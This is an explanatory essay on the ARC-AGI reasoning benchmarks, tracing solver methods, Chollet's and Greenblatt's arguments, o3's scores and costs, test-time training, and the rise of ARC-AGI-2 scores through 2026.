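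Greenblatt expected ARC to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale," if models also get suitable tools and prompts. He thought it plausible that AI could massively accelerate research if developers trained language models with another two to ten orders of magnitude of effective compute and gave them such tools. He did not think a high ARC score would show that this acceleration was close, because people can put a lot of effort into raising the score without improving performance on more realistic tasks.

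He also forecast a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing power and permission to train GPT-4o further could beat typical online workers on the public evaluation tasks, at under $100 per task. He gave them a 35% chance of scoring 85% under the same conditions. After OpenAI announced o3's results that December, he wrote that his predictions looked reasonable and perhaps a bit underconfident about AI progress. OpenAI had used a new model instead of GPT-4o, so the results did not directly test either forecast.

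Others soon improved on his score. Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub*, asked whether frontier models might already have the intelligence that ARC requires. His solver, an evolutionary search built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 58.5% on the public evaluation set. Yet Berman still thought language models generalised poorly beyond their training, so his score did not settle the question for him.

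### Chollet's reply

Chollet replied that Greenblatt had done program synthesis, with GPT-4o providing the intuition that keeps the search manageable. In a comment thread under Greenblatt's post, *LLM + interpreter is considered neurosymbolic rather than just 'scale'*, commenters discussed whether to call the approach "neurosymbolic", a term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit code or rules. Greenblatt said he could accept the label, but that if it covers any system that runs Python, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods means very little. He added that people are also much worse at software engineering without a Python interpreter.

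On the method, Greenblatt and Chollet disagreed only about wording. Greenblatt had built roughly the system that Chollet described to Patel, and he agreed that GPT-4o needed thousands of tries.

But they also disagreed about GPT-4o itself. Chollet had told Patel that language models don't really synthesise new programs on the fly. In Greenblatt's method, GPT-4o wrote all the code in every program that solved a task, either at the first attempt or after a revision, and the checker wrote none of it. The model must therefore have been able to synthesise those programs, however rarely it succeeded. Chollet could say that GPT-4o was retrieving stored programs, but then retrieval would be enough to solve half of a set of tasks that he had designed to resist it. On this point, Greenblatt had the stronger argument.

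ARC Prize responded in September 2024 with an argument about efficiency. It noted that any brute-force search shows the same curve, with accuracy rising steadily as computing power grows exponentially, and that brute force with no AI could solve at least half of ARC. Beating the benchmark with Greenblatt's method would take over 100 million programs per task, whereas people see a handful of possible rules and check those. On this view, a system that needs a hundred guesses to find the right answer only appears intelligent.

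This is a real difference between GPT-4o and a person, but Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't measure it. The formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, and extra guesses add to neither, because GPT-4o tests them against the same few examples that a person sees. The formula has no term for computing power, so by that measure the solver with 8,000 guesses is more intelligent than the one with a single guess. Greenblatt's handwritten examples and text formats do count as added priors, although some of them, such as the lists of connected shapes, only supply what a person gets from eyesight.

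One commenter pointed out that Chollet's claim could still be proved wrong if a language model scored highly by reading the puzzle and writing the answer without running outside code. But in December 2024, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet described o3 as searching through "natural language programs," meaning its written chains of reasoning. If written reasoning counts as a program, almost any language model that succeeds by thinking for longer will confirm his view.

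### Reading a grid as a line of text

The falling-cells puzzle is easy for people partly because they see columns. A language model receives the grid row by row as one long sequence, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are separated by 29 other cells and usually a line break. The model has to reconstruct the columns before it can detect that anything fell.

*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 of the simplest ARC tasks when they were given as plain text, and attributed its failures to trouble keeping track of objects that span several lines. Models did better, though still far from perfectly, on ARC-like tasks that the researchers wrote to fit on a single line. GPT's performance also improved significantly when an existing ARC solver first converted the grids into lists of objects. However, deciding what counts as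 an object is part of solving many ARC tasks, so the solver may have done some of the reasoning.

Showing models pictures of the grids did not solve the problem. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not read the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 cells, and was already quite bad at 8 by 8, which is smaller than the median ARC grid. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) compared five ways of presenting 100 tasks to GPT-4o and found that text alone worked best. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that replacing text with images lowers scores. Its explanation is that images help a model recognise overall patterns, while text gives the exact position and colour of each cell. Using both worked better than using either alone.

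Other researchers changed how the tasks were written as text. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, also gave language models a transposed and a rotated copy of each task, so that columns became rows. Language models usually read text in chunks called tokens. A token can contain two or three digits, which can merge neighbouring cells. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, avoided this by cutting their model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell was a separate token.

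This evidence shows that ARC scores understate how well language models reason, but not by how much. Models still made many mistakes on the single-line tasks, where there were no columns to reconstruct, which suggests that perception is not the whole problem. Greenblatt considered vision an especially large weakness of GPT-4o, but he also thought the model was "very dumb" and that a smart person with only the text could do much better. He wanted ARC to include purely textual tasks, since a test that mixes vision with reasoning is hard to interpret.

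### Test-time training and the 2024 competition

The 2024 competition tested a different obstacle, the fixed weights of an ordinary language model. Entrants could not use GPT-4o, so they worked with small models whose weights they could change. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 1,430 teams took part, and deep learning performed strongly for the first time. Test-time training raised the best score on the private set from 33% to 53.5%, but nobody won the grand prize.

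Three demonstration pairs are very little to train on, so researchers turn them into many small puzzles. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published a detailed version of the method. They hide the output of one demonstration pair and ask the model to predict it from the others. Then they do the same with each of the other pairs. If the pairs are (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), one of these small puzzles adjusts the weights to reduce

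```
− log p( y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ )
```

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct hidden output. The quantity is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and grows as its probability shrinks.

They also flip, rotate and recolour the whole task. Rotating the falling-cells puzzle by 90 degrees makes the cells fall sideways in every pair, so the puzzle still has a consistent rule. This yields up to 250 training examples per task. Training changes only a small set of added weights, which the researchers discard before the next task. Finally, the model predicts the answer for several transformed versions of the test input, and a vote among the predictions decides what to submit.

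This method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public evaluation set. Akyürek and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using a smaller model on 80 tasks. Without the flips, rotations and recolouring, that model solved 55% fewer tasks. It solved 38% fewer when they trained it on each pair separately, without the small puzzles, and 24% fewer when they trained one set of added weights on all the tasks together.

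The method also helped outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning tasks, test-time training on ten examples raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy rose most on tasks with structural rules, such as matching parentheses, but fell on evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann won the 2024 competition as a team called the ARChitects. Their 2025 paper gives scores on the public evaluation set as they added each part of their method to two models:

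| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ARC-like puzzles beforehand | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Plus test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Plus predictions from 16 transformed versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Plus choosing answers by all versions together | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Plus a systematic search for likely answers | 61.4% | 71.6% |

The ARChitects choose between candidate answers by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives each one across the transformed versions. Suppose one candidate gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in three versions, and another gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. The second has the higher average, but its product is 0.007 against 0.1 for the first. Multiplying penalizes wrong answers that look plausible in only some versions, since a correct answer should look plausible in all of them. Averaging scored 66.6% and multiplying scored 71.6%,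 with everything else the same. The final search builds the answer cell by cell and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below 9%. The whole method costs about two cents per task.

These public scores probably overstate how well the methods work. Akyürek and colleagues combined their system with one that writes programs. The combination scored 61.9% on the public evaluation set but only 47.5% on the semi-private set.

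### Writing a program or predicting the grid

If Chollet was right that solving new tasks requires explicit programs, a model that writes code should clearly outperform one that predicts the output grid directly. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, by Li and colleagues, was a good test because its two models differed only in this respect. The researchers wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC training tasks, later 160, and used OpenAI's models to remix them into as many as 400,000 new puzzles.

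Neither approach was clearly better. After the researchers scaled up the training, writing programs solved 38% of the public evaluation tasks and direct prediction solved 43%. The two approaches solved different tasks, and this remained true when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points. A combined system, which tried programs first and used direct prediction when no program fitted the examples, solved 56.75%. One advantage of programs is that the solver can check them against the examples, although about 9% of those that fitted gave the wrong answer on the test input.

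Test-time training narrowed the gap between direct prediction and program writing. The direct-prediction model of Li and colleagues solved only 42.2% of the tasks that their program-writing model solved, about the same as its success rate on all tasks. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their own version of test-time training to the same direct-prediction model, its overall score rose to 53%, and its score on the tasks that programs could solve rose to 73.5%. They concluded that the network had become much better at learning the systematic rules that programs express. So a network can learn many of these rules from a few examples without writing code, as long as its weights can change. This is evidence against the need for explicit programs on ARC-AGI-1, but not against Chollet's broader definition of program synthesis, which includes weights fitted to a single task.

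### Did the models already have the ability?

In 2025, Franzen and colleagues wrote that language models often have the "latent capacities" that ARC requires, and that the real challenge is to create conditions in which models can use them reliably. They blamed many apparent failures of reasoning on poor data formats and implementation details. Unlike Greenblatt, they put little weight on scale, because they thought size alone does not fully solve the problem and their own models were small.

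Their results offer some support. When their search kept every answer that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5%, the correct grid was among the candidates for 83.5% of the tasks, so much of the remaining difficulty was in picking it out. But these were no longer ordinary language models, because they had trained for 98 hours on a powerful chip, on many variations of the 400 public training tasks, and then again on each test task. Before the training on test tasks, the larger model scored 18.3%. Akyürek and colleagues' model scored zero on their 80 sample tasks before any training on puzzles.

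Training beforehand also raises Chollet's objection about anticipating the test. Li and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of new puzzles, some of which may have resembled the evaluation tasks. To avoid this, the ARChitects trained only on variations of the official training tasks. Their model also scored 73.3% on ConceptARC, a separate collection of similar puzzles, so it had not simply adapted to the evaluation set.

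Greenblatt's experiment is better evidence that the ability was already present, because GPT-4o's weights never changed. It shows that an ordinary language model of 2024 could sometimes write a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle, but usually needed many attempts. The competition entries instead show that a language model can learn a new rule from a few examples if its weights can change. That supports Chollet's complaint that ordinary models are frozen, but the extra training took less than a minute per task on a single graphics card.

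## OpenAI's o3 and the jump on ARC-AGI-1

The 2024 competition entries adapted to each puzzle by changing a model's weights. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 instead keep their weights fixed and write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI trains them with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt a problem many times and makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Between September and December 2024, this approach raised OpenAI's best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 5% to 87.5%.

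### Scores before o3

In ARC Prize's tests, o1-preview, the first of these models, scored 18%, while GPT-4o scored 5% with the same prompt. This did not look like a breakthrough, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base language model, had scored 14% in about a tenth of the time. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that o1 was still fitting a curve to data. But it also argued in the same post that writing intermediate steps lets a model combine learned pieces in new ways, which is close to what Chollet means by program synthesis.

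The full o1 followed in December. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that it scored 20.5%, 31% and 35% at its low, medium and high settings, which control how long it thinks. It used about 7,000, 13,000 and 22,000 tokens per task at those settings. A list by Knoop, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces, gives 32% for the high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro, a more expensive version. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which appeared two days before OpenAI announced o3, reports that Berman's evolutionary search had the best verified score, 53.6%, on the leaderboard for solvers that may use commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2* lists a score of 56% on the semi-private tasks for the ARChitects' 2024 competition entry.

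### The December 2024 test

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test an early version of o3, which ARC Prize later called o3-preview, and asked it to run the model at two levels of compute. The results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
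| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

A sample is one complete attempt at a puzzle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that, as she understands it, OpenAI gave o3 the same prompt many times and submitted the most common answer. The scores aren't whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test input.

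The costs are ARC Prize's estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. In January 2025, it put the two runs at about $20 and $3,400 per task. In March it switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, and estimates for the larger run rose to $20,000 per task in *ARC-AGI-2* and up to $30,000 in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. The table uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve these puzzles. The token counts are more reliable than the cost estimates. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher quoted by Tom's Guide, calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per task in the larger run, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

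The larger run used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, or 7.4 doublings, and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's GPT-4o method gained about three points per doubling, but it started from 30%, where many more tasks were still unsolved. Between the two o3 runs, the failure rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, so each doubling removed about 9% of the remaining failures. If that continued, o3 would need another 16 doublings, or about 60,000 times as much compute, to reach 3%, the failure rate of the weaker of the two people who first tried the private tasks. Two data points are too few to support such a forecast, but they show that compute alone was an expensive way to finish the benchmark.

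The small gain makes sense if the extra compute only added more votes. In both runs on the semi-private tasks, each sample came to about 56,000 tokens, so o3 did not think for longer per sample in the larger run. Suppose it produces the correct grid 30% of the time and one particular wrong grid 20% of the time, while its other answers are all different. With six samples, the correct grid beats that wrong one outright only about 53% of the time. With 1,024 samples, it wins almost every time. Extra samples help only on tasks where the model already favours the correct grid, because if a wrong grid is more common, they make it more likely to win.

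### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. Solvers are meant to practise on that set, and the semi-private tasks use different rules. OpenAI gave no further details, so it may have trained on the tasks as they stood or on huge numbers of variations, as some competition teams did. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much the training had helped.

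In June, Chollet had said he would take a score of 80% seriously only if nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. Training on the official practice tasks is a mild breach of that condition at most, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what else the company did.

Mitchell was more bothered. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on the puzzles, only a few examples per task, and ideally little computing power. She thought the 2024 competition winners had violated all three assumptions, and that o3 had violated the last. She also wondered whether o3 had learned concepts or something narrower. A network trained to play the video game Breakout extremely well had done dramatically worse when other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She wanted to see o3 solve variations of the ARC tasks, as well as puzzles outside ARC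 that use the same concepts.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version had less compute at test time, could also read images, and had received further training for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public.

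The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so its score could have been as high as 60%. At the high setting, it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be the easy ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the low and medium settings both scored below 3%.

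So the drop from 76% to 53% has at least three possible causes: a different model, less compute and no training on the puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. The 53% is in some ways the more informative score, because a commercial reasoning model achieved it without direct training on ARC or a solver designed for it. It is about the same as Berman's score, which required a purpose-built search, and far above the 35% that o1 reached at its high setting.

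### More skill or more spending

Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that nobody had compared o1 and o3 at the same cost. The smaller o3 run used more than ten times as much compute per task as o1 at its low setting, and the larger run used more than a thousand times as much. On the usual charts, each step along the cost axis is a tenfold increase, so a straight line means that each further point costs more than the last, even though it looks like healthy progress. Brute force produces the same pattern. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought OpenAI's published data offered little evidence for this.

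He also estimated that, if computing costs per task fell by a factor of four each year, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years, making o3 a preview of what would be affordable around 2030. Costs fell much faster. His other point still holds. A better model should show either a steeper gain from extra compute or a higher ceiling, and the public data could not establish either.

By ARC Prize's token counts, o1's score rose about nine points per doubling as it went from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens per task, although the last step brought only about five. If o1 had kept gaining at these rates up to the 335,000 tokens of the smaller o3 run, it would have scored between 56% and 70%. The o3 preview scored 76% in that run. This extrapolation is shaky, partly because o1 used its tokens in one longer chain, while o3 divided them among six. But it suggests that more tokens could explain at least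 half of the gap between the two models, with tuning and a better model explaining the rest.

### Chollet's revised view

Chollet called the result a "step-function increase" and a genuine breakthrough. He noted that four years of larger models had barely raised the score. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 during roughly that period. Chollet concluded that the old approach of training bigger models on more data was not enough, and that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more compute.

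Chollet still held the theory he had given Patel, that language models fetch stored programs but cannot combine them into new ones. But he now wrote that "the o series of models fixes that." In his account, a chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 searches among many possible chains for one that solves the puzzle.

Chollet compared this search to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. AlphaZero considers several possible moves, judges the resulting positions with a neural network, and spends most of its effort on the most promising lines. A reasoning system could similarly propose several next steps in its argument, have an evaluator model score them, and abandon the weak ones. Chollet wrote that he could "only speculate" about how o3 worked, though he was confident about the general idea.

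Chollet saw two faults in o3 compared with the system he had proposed. A chain of thought can't be run like code, so another model has to judge whether it is right, and that model may err on unfamiliar problems. Greenblatt's solver avoided this by running each program on the demonstration pairs. Chollet also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. He did not consider o3 to be general AI because it still failed some very easy puzzles and, even with 1,024 samples, about 9% of the public tasks.

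In June, Chollet had expected deliberate reasoning to be very hard to build. Six months later, he accepted that a company building language models had produced a version of it. He changed his opinion of current AI systems but kept the same view of what intelligence requires.

Chollet's remark about GPT-4 was somewhat too strong. Berman had reached 53.6% with ordinary language models, a lot of compute and a program that checked the answers. Chollet himself mentions in his article that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set. By late 2024, several methods were solving most of ARC-AGI-1, though o3 was the only one designed as a general-purpose model.

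### One long chain of thought

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that o3 needed no special search. He had at first assumed that o1 searched while answering, but changed his mind in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). There he described how reinforcement learning alone could produce such a model:

1. Collect many problems with answers that a computer can check, such as maths questions and code with tests.
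2. Let the model write whole chains of thought, and reward those that end in the right answer.
3. When the model fails, use a language model to find where the reasoning went wrong and to write a better next step from there.
4. Continue for much longer than developers normally would.

The trained model then writes one chain from beginning to end, as any language model does, with no second model judging its steps, and any backtracking happens in words. When Lambert's own team ran similar training for longer than was useful, their model started to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in a single answer. On this account, the search happens during training, when the model tries many approaches and keeps the ones that work.

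The cost of the ARC test had made many people suspect that o3 used a more elaborate method. Lambert estimated that about $5,000 per task at o1's price meant some 80 million tokens, more than any model could write in one piece. Divided among 1,024 samples, this came to about 78,000 tokens each, a plausible length for a single chain. Based on ARC Prize's token counts, the figure was about 55,000. He also noted that OpenAI's employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. Since o3 came only three months after o1, he thought the simplest explanation was the same method on a larger scale, perhaps with a bigger base model.

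This arithmetic shows that o3 need not have used tree search, but it doesn't rule it out, because a sample of 56,000 tokens could include abandoned branches. In January 2025, ARC Prize still listed o3-preview as using search and o1 as not using it. A reader of Lambert's post suggested that OpenAI might search only during training, turn the results into single chains that begin with a wrong answer and correct it, and train the model to write such chains. Both men would then be partly right.

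Work on chain of thought also predates o1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers found in 2022 that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. Chollet noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that the company was working on combining language models with search. The apparently sudden jump on ARC had been in preparation for at least two years.

### What is known about reasoning models

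OpenAI has not published how it built o3, so the best evidence comes from models that outsiders can inspect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, with most details of their training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without human-labelled reasoning. ARC Prize reports that this raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 40% for the base model to 71%. R1, which also learned from labelled reasoning, scored 76%.

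This counts against the second fault Chollet identified. In subjects where a computer can check the answers, a model can learn to reason without copying human experts. ARC Prize accepted this and even expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human labels, though it thought labels were still necessary for reasoning across many subjects. On ARC itself, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, no better than o1-preview. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was evidently not enough by itself to reach 76%.

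*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined what this training changes by comparing five small and mid-sized reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote almost twice as many sentences but used a similar share of them for straightforward deduction. The main difference was that they more often expressed uncertainty and abandoned one approach to try another.

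*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from their mistakes two to three times as often as ordinary models. When neither type made a detectable mistake, both were right at least 96% of the time. On a benchmark that mostly rewards recognising patterns, the ordinary models did better. ARC should favour a model that recovers well, since the first rule it considers is often wrong and a single wrong cell fails the task. In the falling-cells puzzle, for instance, a model that first considers sorting must be able to reconsider.

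It is less clear whether the training creates abilities or brings out existing ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model supplied only a signal for when to use each kind of step, such as checking or backtracking. The researchers concluded that base models can already perform these steps and that the training teaches when to use them, though the results differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and those trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

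*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that base models could already produce the reasoning they showed after reinforcement learning, and that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can teach a model to reason in ways its base model could not.

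If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it would make rare successes common enough for a model to find them in a few attempts, instead of the thousands per puzzle that Greenblatt made with GPT-4o. But none of these studies examined o3, and their findings from smaller, open models may not apply to it.

### A new ingredient in the same network

Chollet wrote that o3 proved that "architecture is everything." The public evidence doesn't support this if he meant the design of the neural network. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by giving an existing network further training, and Lambert's account of o3 requires no new design. The claim is more plausible if he meant the whole system, including how it learns and how it uses its time on a problem, because OpenAI changed that system and the change mattered. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the base language models of March 2026 do poorly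 on ARC-AGI-1. A reasoning model can therefore be the same network as its predecessor, trained differently, and still contain something the predecessor lacked.

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet said that larger models trained on more text would not be enough, and on ARC he was right. He was wrong about how hard the missing part would be to build. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. Such models learn essentially as believers in scaling had predicted, through rewards for chains of thought that reach correct answers. Lambert's later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes reasoning models as the product of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and more computation per answer.

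In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues ranked the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought reasoning, the ingredient earlier models had lacked, alongside the invention of the transformer. But they qualified Chollet's December 2024 claim that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models. They thought that reasoning models could reliably automate a task only if their training data covered its domain well and something could check their answers, and that human reasoning did not depend on knowledge in this way. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles arguably meet both conditions, because hundreds of them had been online since 2019 and a computer can check every answer.

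## ARC-AGI-2 and whether its scores show learning or preparation

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best reasoning models solved about 3% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95% for its newest model. In that time, models may have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules. Their developers may also have trained them for this kind of puzzle, deliberately or not, and ARC Prize believes they did.

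### Harder puzzles in the same format

Chollet and colleagues began work on the new version in late 2021. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, they worried that brute force could solve too much of the old one. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with program search. Computing power might therefore matter more than reasoning on almost half of the benchmark. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and given out about 10,000 scores on them, and contestants learned a little about the tasks from each score.

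ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids and the all-or-nothing scoring, but its grids are larger and contain more objects. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks require one transformation, such as "objects fall down". The new tasks combine rules, typically in one of these ways:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
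- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and cannot know where the fifth goes before placing the fourth.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.
- **Symbols that the task defines.** Coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and every shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

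The falling-cells puzzle would become a task of this kind if the colour of a corner cell decided whether the tiles fell down or sideways, and a small key at the edge showed which colour each tile turned when it landed. A solver who worked out only that the tiles fall would get no credit.

### How people scored

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025, in 90-minute sessions that paid $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task solved. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. The organisers then discarded every task that fewer than two people had solved, so their statement that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 is true because of how they selected the tasks. A typical person solves far fewer than all of them.

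The human success rate depends on how it is calculated. On the final tasks, ARC Prize found a rate of 75% when it averaged the rates for each task, and 66% when it counted every attempt at a test grid equally. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmarks, puts the average individual at 60%. Scores had no clear relationship with people's occupation or their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles, which supports the claim that the tasks require no special training.

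The new tasks also take people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, while *ARC-AGI-2* gives 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds. By either figure, people need at least five times as long as they did on ARC-AGI-1.

### From 3% to 95%

These are the main scores on the semi-private tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's as OpenAI published it:

| Date | System | Score |
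|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

ARC Prize verified the four scores from 2025. The 2026 scores are reported and deserve somewhat less confidence, especially the last. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives some support for the July figure, as it also puts that model above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

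ARC Prize verifies a score by testing the system on hidden tasks. Under its ARC Prize Verified programme, a panel of outside academics audits this testing. Five AI companies sponsor the development of ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation takes money from the industry whose products it scores, though the audit should limit the harm from that. Verification covers only the score, and ARC Prize cannot inspect how a company trained its model.

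The o3 score means very little, because ARC Prize treats anything below 5% as noise. Scores began to climb in the second half of 2025. By February 2026, the best systems had passed all three estimates of the average person's score, though people as a group still solve every task.

The steep rise is partly what one would expect from tasks that combine several rules. If an ARC-AGI-2 task were like five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row, all of which had to be right, a model that solves 53% of the old tasks, as the released o3 did, would solve about 4% of the new ones. A model that solves 96%, the ARC-AGI-1 score that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives for Gemini 3 Deep Think, would solve 82%. Their actual ARC-AGI-2 scores were 3.0% and 84.6%. This calculation is crude and works less well for weaker systems, such as OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, which scored 3.0% against a predicted 0.5%. But it suggests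 that the two benchmarks largely measure the same ability, and that ARC-AGI-2 magnifies the effect of a model's remaining mistakes.

Costs varied much more than scores. According to ARC Prize (2025), Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, both less than the $5 that human testers earned for a correct answer. Poetiq's system cost $31. ARC Prize judged at the time that engineering would close the remaining accuracy gap but that the efficiency gap would require new science. The Algorithmic Bridge calls GPT-5.6's cost per task negligible, which counts against ARC Prize's judgment about efficiency.

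The foundation's own contest has a stricter efficiency standard because entries run offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announces that 2026 is the contest's last year, with a target of 85% on the private tasks.

### How Poetiq's refinement loop works

Poetiq is a company that builds software around other companies' models. Its ARC solver uses a refinement loop, which means that it proposes a solution, checks it and improves it, over and over, for one task at a time. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the main parts, which fit together like this:

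1. The software gives the language model the demonstration pairs and prompts it to write a program that solves the task.
2. It runs the program and checks the results for errors.
3. If there are errors, the software has the model repair the program, and it repeats the check.
4. It does all this in several independent runs and combines their answers.

Suppose the falling-cells puzzle has a third demonstration pair in which a 6 lands on top of a 4. In one run, the model might begin with a program that sorts each column, which gets the first two pairs right but fails the third because it puts the 4 on top. After seeing this error, the model can replace the program with one that moves the tiles down in their original order. Without the third pair, the loop would accept the sorting program, and its answer could be rejected only if the answers from other runs outvoted it.

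Greenblatt's GPT-4o solver worked similarly, but it needed thousands of programs per task because GPT-4o rarely came close to a correct one. Stronger models make the loop much more useful. Chollet and colleagues report that with the models of late 2025, outside developers could add such loops themselves for the first time and get meaningfully more reliable results.

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% at 38 times the cost. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. When an observer objected that the method was specific to ARC, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general. ARC Prize found that all the loops it had seen so far were specific to one domain.

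Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" more broadly, to include test-time training and long chains of thought in which a model checks and revises its own reasoning. The length of this reasoning can vary widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's Deep Think mode wrote 138,000 and reached the same answer.

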